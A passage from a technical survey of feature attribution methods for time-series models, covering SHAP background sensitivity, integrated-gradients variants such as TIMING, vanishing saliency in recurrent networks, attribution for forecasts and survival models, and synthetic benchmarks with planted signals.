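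More realistic inputs improved the attributions only modestly. Zheng and colleagues compared attributions with planted signals using the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Removing the KL penalty lowered the score of TimeX++ from 0.891 to 0.830 on one artificial dataset and from 0.759 to 0.748 on another. For a transformer classifier, ordinary integrated gradients scored higher than Dynamask and WinIT on all four artificial datasets. Avoiding off-data inputs therefore doesn't guarantee a good attribution. Tests that delete the top features require the same choice of replacement, as a later section discusses.

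### Sensitivity to the background set

Marginal replacement also depends on which records the values come from. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that changing this background set changes the distribution that SHAP is approximating. Even the sign of an attribution score can change, as with the heart rate in the first section. A temperature of 38.5 °C may raise a patient's predicted risk compared with surgical patients who average 37 °C, but lower it compared with sepsis patients who average 39 °C. Larger samples would not bring these two scores closer together, because each is measured against a different group.

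Two background sets from the same population should give similar scores if both are large enough. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a study of cement-like materials made from slag, tried Kernel SHAP with 50, 100, 150 and 200 background records and found that the average importance of each feature barely changed. *RelShap* (2026) argues that using the training data or the full dataset as the background makes little difference, as long as their distributions match. Both papers use tabular data, and averages over many predictions can hide large changes in a single explanation.

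Kim and Park explained one input from each of four time-series datasets with ten different background sets. GroupSegment-SHAP's heat maps stayed similar, while Kernel SHAP's, with each cell as its own feature, varied the most. Their standard setup replaces removed cells with the background average, so changing the background changes only those averages. Some of Kernel SHAP's variation may therefore come from estimating thousands of scores with few model calls. In a separate test on transformer data, replacing the average with zeros or noise lowered GroupSegment-SHAP's deletion score by only 4% to 5%.

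A user can separate these causes by rerunning the explanation three times: with the same background but new masks, with a second background sample from the same population, and with a sample from a different population. If the scores change with new masks alone, the explanation needs more model calls. If they change only with the second sample, the background set is too small. If they change only with the different population, the change reflects a real difference in the comparison, and the user has to decide which group of patients or machines the explanation should refer to.

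## Adapting integrated gradients to a time series

Integrated gradients has its own version of the replacement problem because every point on its path is an altered series, even though it doesn't swap out single values. The usual baseline for a time series is all zeros, so the point a fraction α of the way along the path is αx, the real series x with every value multiplied by α.

*TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) points out two drawbacks of this path. The readings always keep the same relation to one another, and the model may never have been trained on a series with such low values.

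### The same series, scaled down

Suppose a model returns a patient's highest temperature in degrees above normal, and the readings are 2.0 at 1 p.m. and 1.9 at 2 p.m. The 1 p.m. reading is higher at every point on the path, so integrated gradients gives it the full 2.0 and the other reading 0. These attributions correctly identify the reading that set the output, but they don't show that the 2 p.m. reading alone would have produced 1.9. Lan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *What Places an Action Boundary?*, describe the same difficulty in video, where neighboring moments carry overlapping evidence, so a moment may contribute little while its neighbors are present but a lot once they are removed.

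How much the low values matter depends on the data. If zero stands for the average temperature, the point halfway to a high fever is a mild fever, which is an ordinary reading. For an electrocardiogram (ECG), however, a baseline of zeros is a flat line. Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) note in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* that no physiological condition produces such an ECG.

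Getnet and colleagues start the path from a resting ECG instead, since cardiologists also judge changes against one. The two recordings have to line up, because blending two misaligned heartbeats gives two small spikes where there should be one. They therefore try every shift within one heartbeat and keep the one that best matches the recording they want to explain. The scores still satisfy completeness, but they now add up to the difference between the model's output for that recording and its output for the resting ECG. A shift can't fully align recordings with different heart rates, though. In two seconds, a resting heart might beat twice and a runner's four times, so some blends will still contain extra spikes.

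### TIMING

TIMING keeps the baseline of zeros but holds part of the series in place:

1. Choose random segments, each belonging to one variable, and keep them at their true values.
2. Move all other cells from zero to their true values, and average the gradient for each of them along the way.
3. Multiply each moving cell's average gradient by its true value. The kept cells get no score in this round.
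4. Repeat with new masks, and average each cell's scores over the rounds in which it moved.

If mᵢ is 1 for a kept cell and 0 for a moving one (Jang and colleagues write it the other way round), the score from one round is

scoreᵢ(m) = xᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂f(z)/∂xᵢ dα, where zⱼ = xⱼ if mⱼ = 1 and αxⱼ if mⱼ = 0

The TIMING score is the average of scoreᵢ(m) over random masks with mᵢ = 0.

For example, suppose the alarm is x₁x₂², the readings are 2 and 3, and each reading stays at its true value half of the time while the other moves.

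| The other reading | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Moves from zero as well | 6 | 12 |
| Stays at its true value | 18 | 18 |
| **Average** | **12** | **15** |

The first row is ordinary integrated gradients. The second is occlusion, because moving a single cell from zero to its true value changes the output by exactly as much as occluding it would. For the alarm, TIMING therefore mixes the two methods in proportions determined by the share of cells it keeps.

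Running the whole path for every mask would be slow. Jang and colleagues prove that averaging over masks and averaging along the path can be done in either order, so TIMING draws a new mask at each step of a single path. It averages each cell's gradients over the steps in which the cell moved, then multiplies the average by the cell's value. This takes no more gradient calculations than ordinary integrated gradients.

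The shortcut makes the settings important. By default, TIMING draws 50 segments of 10 to 48 time steps for each mask, numbers that Jang and colleagues chose on hospital records with 48 hours and 32 variables. Under the published procedure, a reading from the first hour of such a record moves in about 84% of the steps along the path, but one from the middle moves in only about 27%, so its score is based on far fewer gradients. In a 48-hour record with a single variable, all 50 segments would fall on that variable, so even the first reading would move in only 0.3% of the steps.

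Lan and colleagues found that the defaults kept an average of 36% of the time steps in one of their datasets fixed throughout, so those steps scored zero whether or not the model used them. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, encountered the same problem with windows of 96 steps. TIMING's code already counts how often it keeps each cell fixed, so users can check these counts before trusting a score of zero.

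Keeping segments in place brings the altered series closer to the real one overall, but it also creates jumps. With raw temperatures of 38.0, 38.4, 38.8, 39.2 and 39.6 °C, keeping the third and fourth readings and halving the others, as happens halfway along the path, gives 19.0, 19.2, 38.8, 39.2 and 19.8. A model that reacts to sudden changes may respond more strongly to these jumps than to anything in the real series. Masking whole segments creates fewer jumps than masking single cells. In Jang and colleagues' deletion test on hospital records, about half of TIMING's modest gain over integrated gradients disappeared when they masked single cells.

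### What the lost completeness costs

The alarm's TIMING scores of 12 and 15 add up to 27, although the output rises by only 18. The sum can also be too small. In the highest-temperature example, TIMING gives the 1 p.m. reading 1.05 and the 2 p.m. reading 0, but the output is 2.0. In rounds where the 2 p.m. reading stays at 1.9, the 1 p.m. reading scores only 0.1, because it affects the output only as it rises from 1.9 to 2.0. In the other rounds it scores 2.0.

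Jang and colleagues acknowledge the loss but say that averaging over many starting points offers "richer insights into when and how each feature contributes". That is a fair defense if a user only wants to rank the cells, but the user can no longer say that a reading accounts for a third of the alarm score, or compare such shares between two patients. Multiplying TIMING's scores of 12 and 15 by 18/27 would give 8 and 10, which have the right sum but no clear meaning. Reporting the ordinary scores of 6 and 12 next to TIMING's is more informative, because a large difference shows that a reading's effect depends on the others.

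The user also loses the check on numerical accuracy. TIMING takes each gradient at the start of a step, which is as inaccurate as taking it at the end, and the user can't detect the resulting error from a completeness gap. A partial substitute is to fix one mask and check that the scores along the full path add up to f(x) minus the output at that path's starting point. Doing this for a few masks shows whether there are enough steps. Repeating TIMING with new random masks then shows how much its scores vary.

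Lan and colleagues break up the relations between readings while keeping completeness. They restore the time steps one at a time in random order, add up the gradients along the way and average the scores over many orders. Every such path runs from the baseline to the input, so the scores have the right sum. The two temperatures get 1.05 and 0.95, which shows that the 2 p.m. reading can almost fully substitute for the 1 p.m. reading. TIMING can't show this because it never holds the 1 p.m. reading at zero while the 2 p.m. reading rises.

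The exact form of this method gives Shapley values, so the alarm's two readings each get 9. To save computation, Lan and colleagues let each step start moving before the previous one has finished, so the number of gradient calculations needn't grow with the length of the series. If the steps overlap completely, they all move together and the result is integrated gradients again. Lan and colleagues apply the method to models that find where an action in a video starts and ends. The artificial edges between restored and missing moments may themselves shift the predicted boundary, so they restore neighboring moments together. In their illustration, this leaves one such edge, compared with four for a fully random order.

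### Scoring segments and frequencies

A different kind of adaptation leaves the path alone and changes what gets a score. Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *InteDisUX*, add up the integrated gradients scores within each segment, which preserves completeness, and let the segments grow to suit the series. Their method starts with many short segments of equal length and tries every merger of two neighbors. It judges each merger by two quantities:

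- The discrimination gain is the increase in the average distance between the shapes of neighboring segments.
- The faithfulness gain comes from reversing the highest-scoring segment in time and measuring how far the model's confidence in the correct class falls. The gain is the increase in this fall.

InteDisUX considers only mergers where neither gain is negative, makes the one with the largest discrimination gain, and repeats until none are left. It scores a merged segment by adding the two old scores, so it doesn't need to compute the gradients again.

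Tran and colleagues compared InteDisUX with three versions of LIME for time series, on 12 datasets and five types of network. InteDisUX was the most faithful on all 12 datasets, and it was more robust to noise than LIMESegment, the strongest of the three, on eight. However, InteDisUX uses the same measure of faithfulness to guide its mergers. In a fairer test, they kept LIMESegment's segments and replaced only its scores with integrated gradients, which improved faithfulness on 11 of the 12 datasets.

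Reversal is also a weak test for patterns that look the same backwards. Reversing a constant fever of 39 °C, for example, changes nothing even if the model relies on the fever completely. Merging segments can hide neighbors with opposite scores, as pooling old events can in TimeSHAP, so the scores of the original short segments are worth keeping.

Segments are still stretches of time, which is no help if the model relies on a rhythm. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, extend integrated gradients to frequencies and other components of a series. A frequency k has two parts, the height aₖ of its cosine wave and the height bₖ of its sine wave. With a baseline of zeros, its score is

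IGₖ = ∫₀¹ (aₖ × ∂f/∂aₖ + bₖ × ∂f/∂bₖ) dα

with both gradients taken at αx. The scores of all the frequencies add up to f(x) − f(0). The same approach works for any conversion that is reversible and differentiable, such as splitting a series into a trend and a seasonal pattern, or splitting brain recordings into separate sources.

In one case study, the model estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. For a recording with an error of less than one beat per minute, the attribution scores concentrated on the heart's frequency and twice that frequency. For another, with an error of about 27 beats per minute, they fell on frequencies unrelated to the heart. A map of scores over time steps would hardly have shown that the model was following interference.

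Frequency scores don't fix the problem with the path. Halving the strength of every frequency also halves every reading, so the model still receives the same scaled-down series. Kechris and colleagues acknowledge that they used a straight path from zeros throughout, and mention a filtered copy of the recording as an alternative baseline. If the copy lacks only the frequencies caused by arm movement, for example, everything else stays at its true value along the path, and the scores divide up only the effect of those frequencies.

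*MIX* (Tran, Doan and colleagues, 2025) combines both ideas. It uses wavelets, which describe a series by averages and differences over stretches of several lengths. For example, the pairs (10, 12) and (15, 15) have averages of 11 and 15 and differences of 2 and 0. *MIX* scores overlapping segments at each level of detail and uses the results from one level to refine those at another.

### Low scores for early steps in recurrent networks

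A recurrent network reads a series one step at a time and carries a memory h forward. The first reading can reach the output only through every later update of the memory, so its gradient is a long product:

∂f/∂x₁ = ∂f/∂h_T × ∂h_T/∂h_T₋₁ × … × ∂h₂/∂h₁ × ∂h₁/∂x₁

If each update multiplies the gradient by 0.8, only 0.6% of it is left after 23 updates. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, called the effect on attributions "vanishing saliency". They found that gradients faded even in the LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers and help it learn from earlier steps.

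A faded gradient can correctly show that an early reading has little effect. If the memory is 0.8 times the old memory plus the new reading, the first of 24 readings has only 0.6% of the last one's effect. But the gradient can also be tiny for a reading that the model relies on, as in the earlier example where the output had stopped changing. Ismail and colleagues ran experiments that contain both cases. They made artificial series of 100 steps and planted the signal that determined the class near the beginning, in the middle or near the end. The table shows the overlap between the gradient's size and the series itself, and a higher value is better.

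| Position of the signal | LSTM accuracy | LSTM overlap | Accuracy with input-cell attention | Overlap with input-cell attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| Middle | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| Late | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

The LSTM was barely better than guessing when the signal came early. It had not learned to use that signal, so low attribution scores there were correct. When the signal was in the middle, the LSTM was almost always right, yet the gradients did not highlight the signal at all.

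At every step, input-cell attention gives the network a weighted mixture of all the readings so far, so each reading has a short path to the output. This improved the attribution maps, but it requires training a new model, and the new model's maps don't explain the original.

They also classified brain scans by the task a person was performing. Each task was followed by a rest period that carried no information about it, yet more than 70% of the LSTM's top-scoring features came from the rest period. Removing the top 10% lowered its accuracy by only 2%. When they removed the features that the input-cell model ranked highest, the ordinary LSTM's accuracy fell by 6%. The LSTM had been using those features, although its own gradients gave them low scores.

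Ismail and colleagues used the plain gradient to represent all gradient methods, which is a little unfair to integrated gradients. If only the early time steps affect the output, completeness means that their attributions sum to the entire difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline. When later time steps matter too, completeness doesn't guarantee the early ones any particular share. The relevant gradients may also be large on only a short part of the path from the baseline to the input, so the calculation can need many points along the path to capture them.

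To check whether a low score for the early steps means the model ignores them, the user can occlude those steps and run the model again. In a 24-hour record, the user could replace the first eight hours as one block, because replacing single readings leaves the same information in their neighbors. Taking the replacement blocks from other patients whose readings match this patient's at the ninth hour avoids an artificial jump where the block ends. The user should try about 20 such blocks and look at the size of each change in the output, because rises and falls can cancel in an average.

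If the output changes clearly while the early scores are near zero, the model uses early information that the attribution doesn't reflect. If the output barely changes, later readings may contain the same information, which the user can test by replacing some of them together with the early block. If the output still doesn't respond to the early hours, the low scores are faithful to this model. The early hours may still help to predict the outcome, as they did in the artificial data, where an LSTM with an added attention layer reached 100% accuracy on the early signal. Training a second model with more direct access to the early steps would show whether they contain useful information that the first model doesn't use.

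## Explaining forecasts and other outputs that unfold over time

Many sequence models return more than one output. A forecaster may predict the temperature for each of the next 24 hours, and a hospital model may return a new risk score every five minutes. An attribution for such a model has to state which output it explains. Each score therefore needs an index for the output time as well as for the input time and the variable:

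φ(t, i, h) = the contribution of variable i at time step t to output h

With 24 hourly readings of 14 variables and a forecast for 24 hours, that makes 336 × 24 = 8,064 scores.

The simplest approach is to explain one output at a time. Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik (2020), in *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, did this with SHAP and occlusion for forecasts of household electricity use and drugstore sales. Averaging the attribution maps for all horizons (the distances into the future) can hide opposing effects. If a reading adds 2 °C to tonight's forecast and takes 2 °C off tomorrow's, its average score is zero. It is better to explain the forecasts for the hours that matter for a decision, such as the predicted peak in demand.

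A forecasting model computes all its outputs from the same readings. A running risk score is more complicated because new readings arrive between outputs.

### Fourteen methods on a critical-care model

Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, studied a model that predicts every five minutes whether a patient's circulation will fail within 12 hours. A seven-day stay has 2,016 time steps with 231 variables each, or 465,696 input values. A full attribution has a score for every input value for each of the 2,016 outputs, or about 939 million scores for one patient.

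They applied 14 methods, including integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP, occlusion, FIT and Dynamask, to two patients. Some of the methods give each output its own map, and for these they compared the maps from two consecutive time steps, five minutes apart, during circulatory failure. The maps differed considerably, although little should change that quickly in a patient whose circulation has already failed. The gradient and SHAP maps also gave most of the credit to the current time step and almost none to earlier ones.

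Some of this change may be harmless. Suppose a model returns the latest temperature. Its map for step 199 has one bright cell, at step 199, and its map for step 200 has one at step 200. The bright cells don't overlap when the maps are aligned by clock time, but the maps are identical when aligned by lag, the number of steps before the output. Yadav and Subbian judged the maps by eye, so their results don't distinguish this kind of shift from unstable scores.

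Occlusion and two similar methods, feature ablation and feature permutation, also gave nonzero scores to readings taken after the prediction being explained. Yadav and Subbian had masked the model's attention so that each prediction would depend only on current and earlier readings. If the mask works, changing a later reading can't affect the prediction, so that reading's score must be exactly zero.

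A non-zero score for a reading after the prediction time points to a mistake in the calculation or in the model, though the study presents it as a weakness of the attribution methods. For example, an occlusion window that covers steps on both sides of the prediction time may spread its score over the later steps. The model may also be using later readings. It groups consecutive readings into segments, and if the mask only separates whole segments, a prediction early in a segment could still use the readings that follow it. That would also make the model look more accurate than it is. The study doesn't identify the cause, but changing every reading after step 199 and checking whether the output at step 199 stays the same would show whether the model uses later readings.

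As a remedy, Yadav and Subbian recommend learned masks such as Dynamask and ExtremalMask, the second of which also learns the replacement values. The maps from these methods changed more smoothly and had higher scores shortly before the circulation failed. However, Dynamask is trained to produce smooth masks, so smoothness isn't evidence that it is faithful, and the study didn't test faithfulness. These methods also produced a single map for the whole stay. A high score at hour 10 could come from the reading's effect on a prediction at hour 50, so the map doesn't explain any particular alarm.

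### Cutting the record at the time of the output

The practical rule is to explain each output only from what was available to the model at that time. Suppose a monitor adds half of the previous temperature reading to the current one:

sₜ = xₜ + 0.5 · xₜ₋₁

The readings at 1, 2 and 3 p.m. are 1, 2 and 3 °C above normal, and the monitor uses 0 for the time before 1 p.m. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients, SHAP and occlusion all give these scores:

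| Explained output | 1 p.m. reading | 2 p.m. reading | 3 p.m. reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at 1 p.m.: 1 | 1 | Not yet available | Not yet available |
| Score at 2 p.m.: 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 | Not yet available |
| Score at 3 p.m.: 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

To explain the 2 p.m. score, the user cuts the record after 2 p.m. and only then prepares the data, chooses replacement values and computes the attribution. Skipping the cut can let the 3 p.m. reading in, even though the monitor's formula never uses it for the 2 p.m. score:

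- If the software explains the sum of all three outputs, the 2 p.m. reading gets 2 + 1 = 3. One of those points belongs to an output that didn't exist yet at 2 p.m.
- If occlusion replaces the 2 p.m. reading by interpolating between its neighbors, the replacement is also 2, so the reading scores 0. Carrying the 1 p.m. reading forward uses only the past and gives a score of 1.
- If the software subtracts the patient's average over the whole record, the 2 p.m. reading becomes 0. At 2 p.m. the average was only 1.5, so the reading should have been 0.5.

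Likewise, if a model uses weather predictions to make a forecast, the explanation should use the predictions available at the time, not the weather that followed.

Nguyen and Guilloux (2026), in *DynSurvX*, apply this rule to survival models, which predict how long a patient will live or remain free of some event. Their method uses only the patient's history up to the prediction and recalculates the explanation as new measurements arrive. To save time, it first scores each variable's whole history as one feature, then divides the histories of the important variables into shorter and shorter intervals. This took 41–80% less computation than WindowSHAP on three datasets. The shortcut can miss a variable with a low overall score but a strong effect at one moment, so they advise users to vary the cutoff for which variables count as important.

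### TempShap explains the error

*TempShap* (October 2026) gives every cell a separate score for every forecast horizon. It treats the cells as the players in a Shapley calculation and replaces removed cells with the variable's average in the training data. The payout is not the forecast, though, but its negative squared error:

v(S) = −(y − ŷ_S)²

Here y is the actual value and ŷ_S is the forecast when the model keeps only the cells in S. A cell's score is positive if the cell made the forecast more accurate and negative if it made the forecast worse.

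This is easy to misread. Suppose a forecaster predicts 5 by adding two readings, 3 and 2, and removed readings become 0. The table shows the scores for two possible outcomes.

| What the scores explain | Outcome | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast | Any | 3 | 2 |
| The error | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| The error | 1 | −9 | −6 |

If the outcome is 4, removing both readings would raise the squared error from 1 to 16, so they share credit for reducing it by 15. If the outcome is 1, removing both would lower the squared error from 16 to 1, so they share blame for increasing it by 15. The inputs, model and forecast are the same in both cases.

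TempShap therefore can't explain a forecast when someone has to act on it. For a forecast of demand 24 hours ahead, the scores become available only after those 24 hours. A grid operator who took a score of −9 to mean that a reading lowered the forecast would also be wrong, because the reading raised it by 3.

Explaining errors is useful for finding faulty inputs, however. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, a model predicted how long hospital procedures would take, and the researchers deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. A plot of how one room's label affected the error clearly showed when the swap began, because the label switched from reducing the error to increasing it. The same kind of plot revealed a real, temporary configuration problem at the hospital.

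TempShap estimates its scores by permutation sampling, pairing each random order with its reverse. One such pair gives the exact scores for an affine forecaster, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. This is because each term in the forecast's squared error involves at most two cells, and a pair of opposite orders splits every two-cell term equally, as it did for the alarm's two readings.

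For weather data with 336 cells, one pair takes 2 × 337 = 674 model runs. Each run returns forecasts for all horizons, so scoring 24 horizons takes no more runs than scoring one. Other forecasters need more pairs. For a recurrent network on the weather data, the typical error of the scores was 22% with one pair and 4% with 32 pairs. For a transformer on exchange rates, it was still 36% with 32 pairs.

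The deletion tests used weather, electrical transformer and exchange-rate data, with three kinds of forecaster each trained three times on each dataset, for 27 runs in total. The tests compared TempShap with removing one cell at a time and with PAX-TS, which perturbs cells locally by several amounts. A higher score means deleting the cells a method ranked highest made the forecasts worse sooner.

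| Ranking of cells | Median score, deleted cells set to average | Median score, deleted cells filled conditionally |
|---|---|---|
| TempShap, signed | 0.931 | 0.097 |
| TempShap, ignoring signs | 0.901 | 0.269 |
| PAX-TS | 0.902 | 0.212 |
| Removing one cell at a time | 0.892 | 0.216 |

When averages replaced the deleted cells, TempShap's signed ranking beat PAX-TS in 24 of the 27 runs. With conditional replacement, it won only 3. TempShap had computed its rankings with averages, so the first test matched its assumption. Deletion by signed ranking also starts with the cells that reduced the error and leaves those that increased it, which helps in a test that measures error. The results support using TempShap to find cells that matter for accuracy under average replacement, but they don't show that it is more faithful in general.

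Users who want to explain the forecast itself can use the forecast as the payout instead. In the paper's nine combinations of dataset and model, this change moved the average time of the important inputs by at most 0.3 steps and changed the top variable only once. Users still need the right payout to get the signs and sizes of the attributions right, as the example with the two readings shows.

### NVExplain and a ranking fixed in advance

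In *NVExplain*, Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026) try to explain each horizon from the forecaster's internal representation. They slide a window along the series, record the embedding at each position and measure how far it moves at each step. They call this movement "semantic flow". An optional second stage fits a simple linear model to forecasts for realistic altered versions of the series. The first stage needs embeddings, so it doesn't work with a forecaster that returns only predictions.

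NVExplain was tested on MOMENT, a pretrained forecaster, with 72 forecast horizons. A horizon passed if replacing the top-ranked time steps with averages changed its forecast by at least a set amount, and by clearly more than replacing random or low-ranked steps did. The table shows the share of horizons that passed and the running time.

| Dataset | Integrated gradients | TimeSHAP | NVExplain, flow only | NVExplain, both stages |
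|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical transformer | 83.8%, 52 s | 99.1%, 20 s | 99.1%, 2 s | 96.8%, 2 s |
| Exchange rates | 83.8%, 54 s | 67.6%, 31 s | 88.9%, 6 s | 59.9%, 9 s |
| Influenza-like illness | 76.1%, 232 s | 44.4%, 159 s | 67.1%, 10 s | 50.6%, 22 s |
| Weather | 48.5%, 259 s | 64.8%, 133 s | 96.3%, 15 s | 72.1%, 71 s |

These results look impressive, but the published formula gives a reason to doubt them. Before a final rescaling that keeps the order, the score for lag j and horizon h is

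S(j, h) = Σ m₍ₐ₎ · exp(−a/s_h), summed over a = 0, 1, …, j − 1

where m₍ₐ₎ is the embedding's movement a steps before the latest one. No term can be negative, so the score can never fall as j grows. For example, movements of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 give scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Any other movements would give the same ranking, apart from ties.

If the software follows this formula, NVExplain ranks the time steps in the same order for every series, model and horizon. The paper's example map concentrates on recent steps, so the top-ranked steps are presumably always the latest ones. The high pass rates may then show only that MOMENT relies heavily on recent readings. A comparison with a rule that always ranks the latest readings first would settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

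The horizon enters the formula only through s_h, a user-chosen width that grows with the horizon. Two forecasters with the same embeddings but different output layers would get the same map, even if only one of them used yesterday's readings for tomorrow's forecast.

### DynSHAP and survival curves

A survival model returns a curve of a patient's chance of survival over time, such as 90% at one year and 60% at five. If the averages for all patients are 95% and 70%, an explanation has to account for this patient being 5 points below average at one year and 10 points below at five. A recent bleed may explain most of the first difference, and the patient's age most of the second.

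*DynSHAP* (Anokhina, Jürß and Liò, 2026) therefore calculates separate SHAP values for each horizon. It divides the patient's history into time bins and treats each variable in each bin as one feature. One version uses marginal replacement, and another, Temporal DynSHAP, uses a form of conditional replacement in which a linear model uses the previous bin to predict the removed values.

They tested both on artificial patients, using two neural networks, DySurv and Dynamic-DeepHit. The table shows the root mean square error relative to reference scores.

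| Method | DySurv | Dynamic-DeepHit |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional replacement | 0.0032 | 0.0273 |
| Marginal replacement | 0.0064 | 0.0135 |
| Random noise | 0.0077 | 0.0265 |

Conditional replacement halved the error for DySurv but doubled it for Dynamic-DeepHit, where it did no better than random noise by this measure. The reference scores also used conditional replacement, with the true distribution of the data, so the test measures how well each version approximates conditional scores, not how well it reflects what the networks used.

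For Dynamic-DeepHit on real records of liver patients, marginal replacement assigned almost all the credit to the last time bin, while conditional replacement assigned more to earlier bins. Anokhina and colleagues warn that marginal replacement may overstate the importance of recent data. But Dynamic-DeepHit passes the last measurement directly to its final layers, so it may in fact rely mainly on that measurement. Occluding the early bins as a block, as in the previous section's check for recurrent networks, would help to show whether the network uses them.

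### When an explanation changes

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Delta-XAI*, point out that a sepsis risk of 50% means recovery if it was 90% before, but deterioration if it was 10%. They therefore explain the change between two outputs. For a linear and complete method with a fixed baseline, such as integrated gradients, this only requires subtracting the earlier map from the later one, after lining them up by clock time. The change then has three parts, which the temperature monitor illustrates. Its score rose by 1.5 between 2 and 3 p.m.:

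- The new 3 p.m. reading added 3.
- The contribution of the 2 p.m. reading fell from 2 to 1, which took away 1.
- The 1 p.m. reading dropped out of the calculation, which took away 0.5.

The second part shows that a reading's attribution can change even when the reading, the model and the method stay the same. The explanation can also change when the output doesn't, because a falling temperature can offset the effect of a rising heart rate.

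Subtracting maps is misleading for methods without these properties. Kim and colleagues found that it gave implausible results for Dynamask. Subtraction also fails if the baseline changes, for example because the software updates the patient's average every hour. The difference between the maps then includes the change in the model's output for the baseline.

*DeltaSHAP* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) addresses the narrower question of how much the newest measurements changed the risk. The method compares the output with and without those measurements, and it can fill the gap by carrying the previous values forward. For the monitor, this would give a 3 p.m. score of 2 + 1 = 3 instead of 4, so the new reading gets an attribution of 1. DeltaSHAP leaves out the rise from 2.5 to 3, which would have happened even without a new reading, so it doesn't explain the whole rise on the screen. It suits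 a nurse who wants to know whether the latest measurement raised the risk.

Running the attribution method several times on the same record shows how much the scores vary when the data stay the same, which helps the user judge whether a changed explanation reflects new data or an unstable method. If heart rate's score rises from 0.10 to 0.18 within five minutes, the rise probably reflects new data when repeated runs differ by only 0.01, but it could be due to the method alone when they differ by 0.10. Using the same background sample at both times avoids adding another source of change.

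Integrated gradients with a fixed baseline gives the same scores on every run, so repeating it is not a test of their stability. After the usual check on the number of steps, the user can instead add noise smaller than the sensor's measurement error to the readings and recompute the scores. If the noise reorders the scores but barely changes the output, the scores of single cells are too unstable to interpret, though the total for a longer segment may be stable. If the scores pass these checks, the user can test directly whether the new heart rate changed the output by putting the old one back into the new record and rerunning the model.

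An out-of-date explanation can also mislead. *AdaptiveDeltaXAI* (Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues, 2026) monitors data centers and computes a new explanation only when the anomaly score departs from its recent average, the inputs drift or the last explanation gets too old. On artificial temperature data, it computed explanations for about 8% of the time steps. It explains changes with SWING, a version of integrated gradients from *Delta-XAI* that starts its paths from earlier stretches of the series instead of zeros. The paper's test on 50 outputs did not support the claim that SWING is more faithful than the alternatives.

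Between updates, the system displays the last map and labels it as old, because its scores add up to an earlier change in the output. On one public dataset, the update schedule produced new explanations for only 75% of the events. For the rest, an engineer would have had only a map from before the event.

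## Testing attributions where the right answer is known

Nobody knows which readings a network trained on hospital records uses, so there is no correct attribution to compare a method's scores with. Researchers therefore also test attribution methods on artificial data, where they plant a signal that distinguishes the classes and choose where it appears. If a model predicts well on such data, a good attribution should highlight the planted signal.

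### Building the test

Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, presents a software package for the usual procedure:

1. Generate a background for each series, such as random noise or a seasonal wave.
2. Add a pattern that depends on the class, such as a single pulse for one class and a burst of oscillation for the other. Record the time steps it covers.
3. Train a model and check that it is accurate on new series.
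4. Compute attributions for the new series and compare them with the recorded steps.

The pattern's position should vary at random, so that the model can't recognize a class by position alone. Other differences between the classes can arise by accident. Suppose the background is noise with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the pattern raises 40% of the steps by 1 in one class and by 2 in the other. Standardizing each series then shifts the average of the background steps to about −0.36 in the first class and −0.57 in the second. A model could use the background to tell the classes apart, and an attribution that correctly showed this would score worse on the test.

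The comparison uses precision and recall. If the signal covers 10 of 100 steps, and 6 of the 8 highest-scoring steps belong to it, precision is 6/8 = 75% and recall is 6/10 = 60%. Selecting more steps usually raises recall and lowers precision, so researchers try many cutoffs and report the area under the precision curve, the recall curve or the precision–recall curve.

A random ranking of time steps has an area under the precision–recall curve about equal to the share of steps that contain the signal. An area of 0.4 is therefore decent if the signal covers 10% of the series but no better than random if it covers 40%. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) correct for this in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* by subtracting the share from the area and dividing the result by one minus the share. The area of 0.4 then becomes 0.33 in the first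 case and 0 in the second.

Scoring an attribution against a planted signal requires no altered inputs, so nobody has to choose a replacement value. In *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, Zheng and colleagues give this as a reason for adding such a test for forecasters. Their artificial series have four variables and 96 time steps, and a coin toss for each variable decides whether it contains a signal that drives the next 24 steps.

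### What an accurate model can ignore

An accurate model may use only part of the planted signal. In a typical dataset from their 2020 benchmark, Ismail and colleagues added 1 to every cell in a box for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The larger boxes covered more than 35% of the grid's 2,500 cells, or over 875. If the background is noise with a standard deviation of 1, a model that averages just three cells in such a box is right 96% of the time, enough to meet the benchmark's 95% accuracy requirement. A faithful attribution for this model would highlight only those three cells, so its recall would be below 0.4%.

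Low recall is therefore weak evidence against an attribution method. Low precision is more worrying because cells outside the signal shouldn't help the model, although the model may still respond to them.

It also helps to check that replacing the signal with fresh background reduces the model's accuracy to the level of guessing, and that replacing everything except the signal leaves accuracy almost unchanged. If replacing half of the signal also barely changes accuracy, the model doesn't need the whole signal.

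A more certain solution is to write the model by hand, as Matuszek and colleagues did for molecules. This leaves no doubt about what the model uses, but handwritten models are much simpler than the networks people want to explain. *XAI-Units* (2025) compares attribution methods on both handwritten and trained models for tabular data.

### The 2020 benchmark

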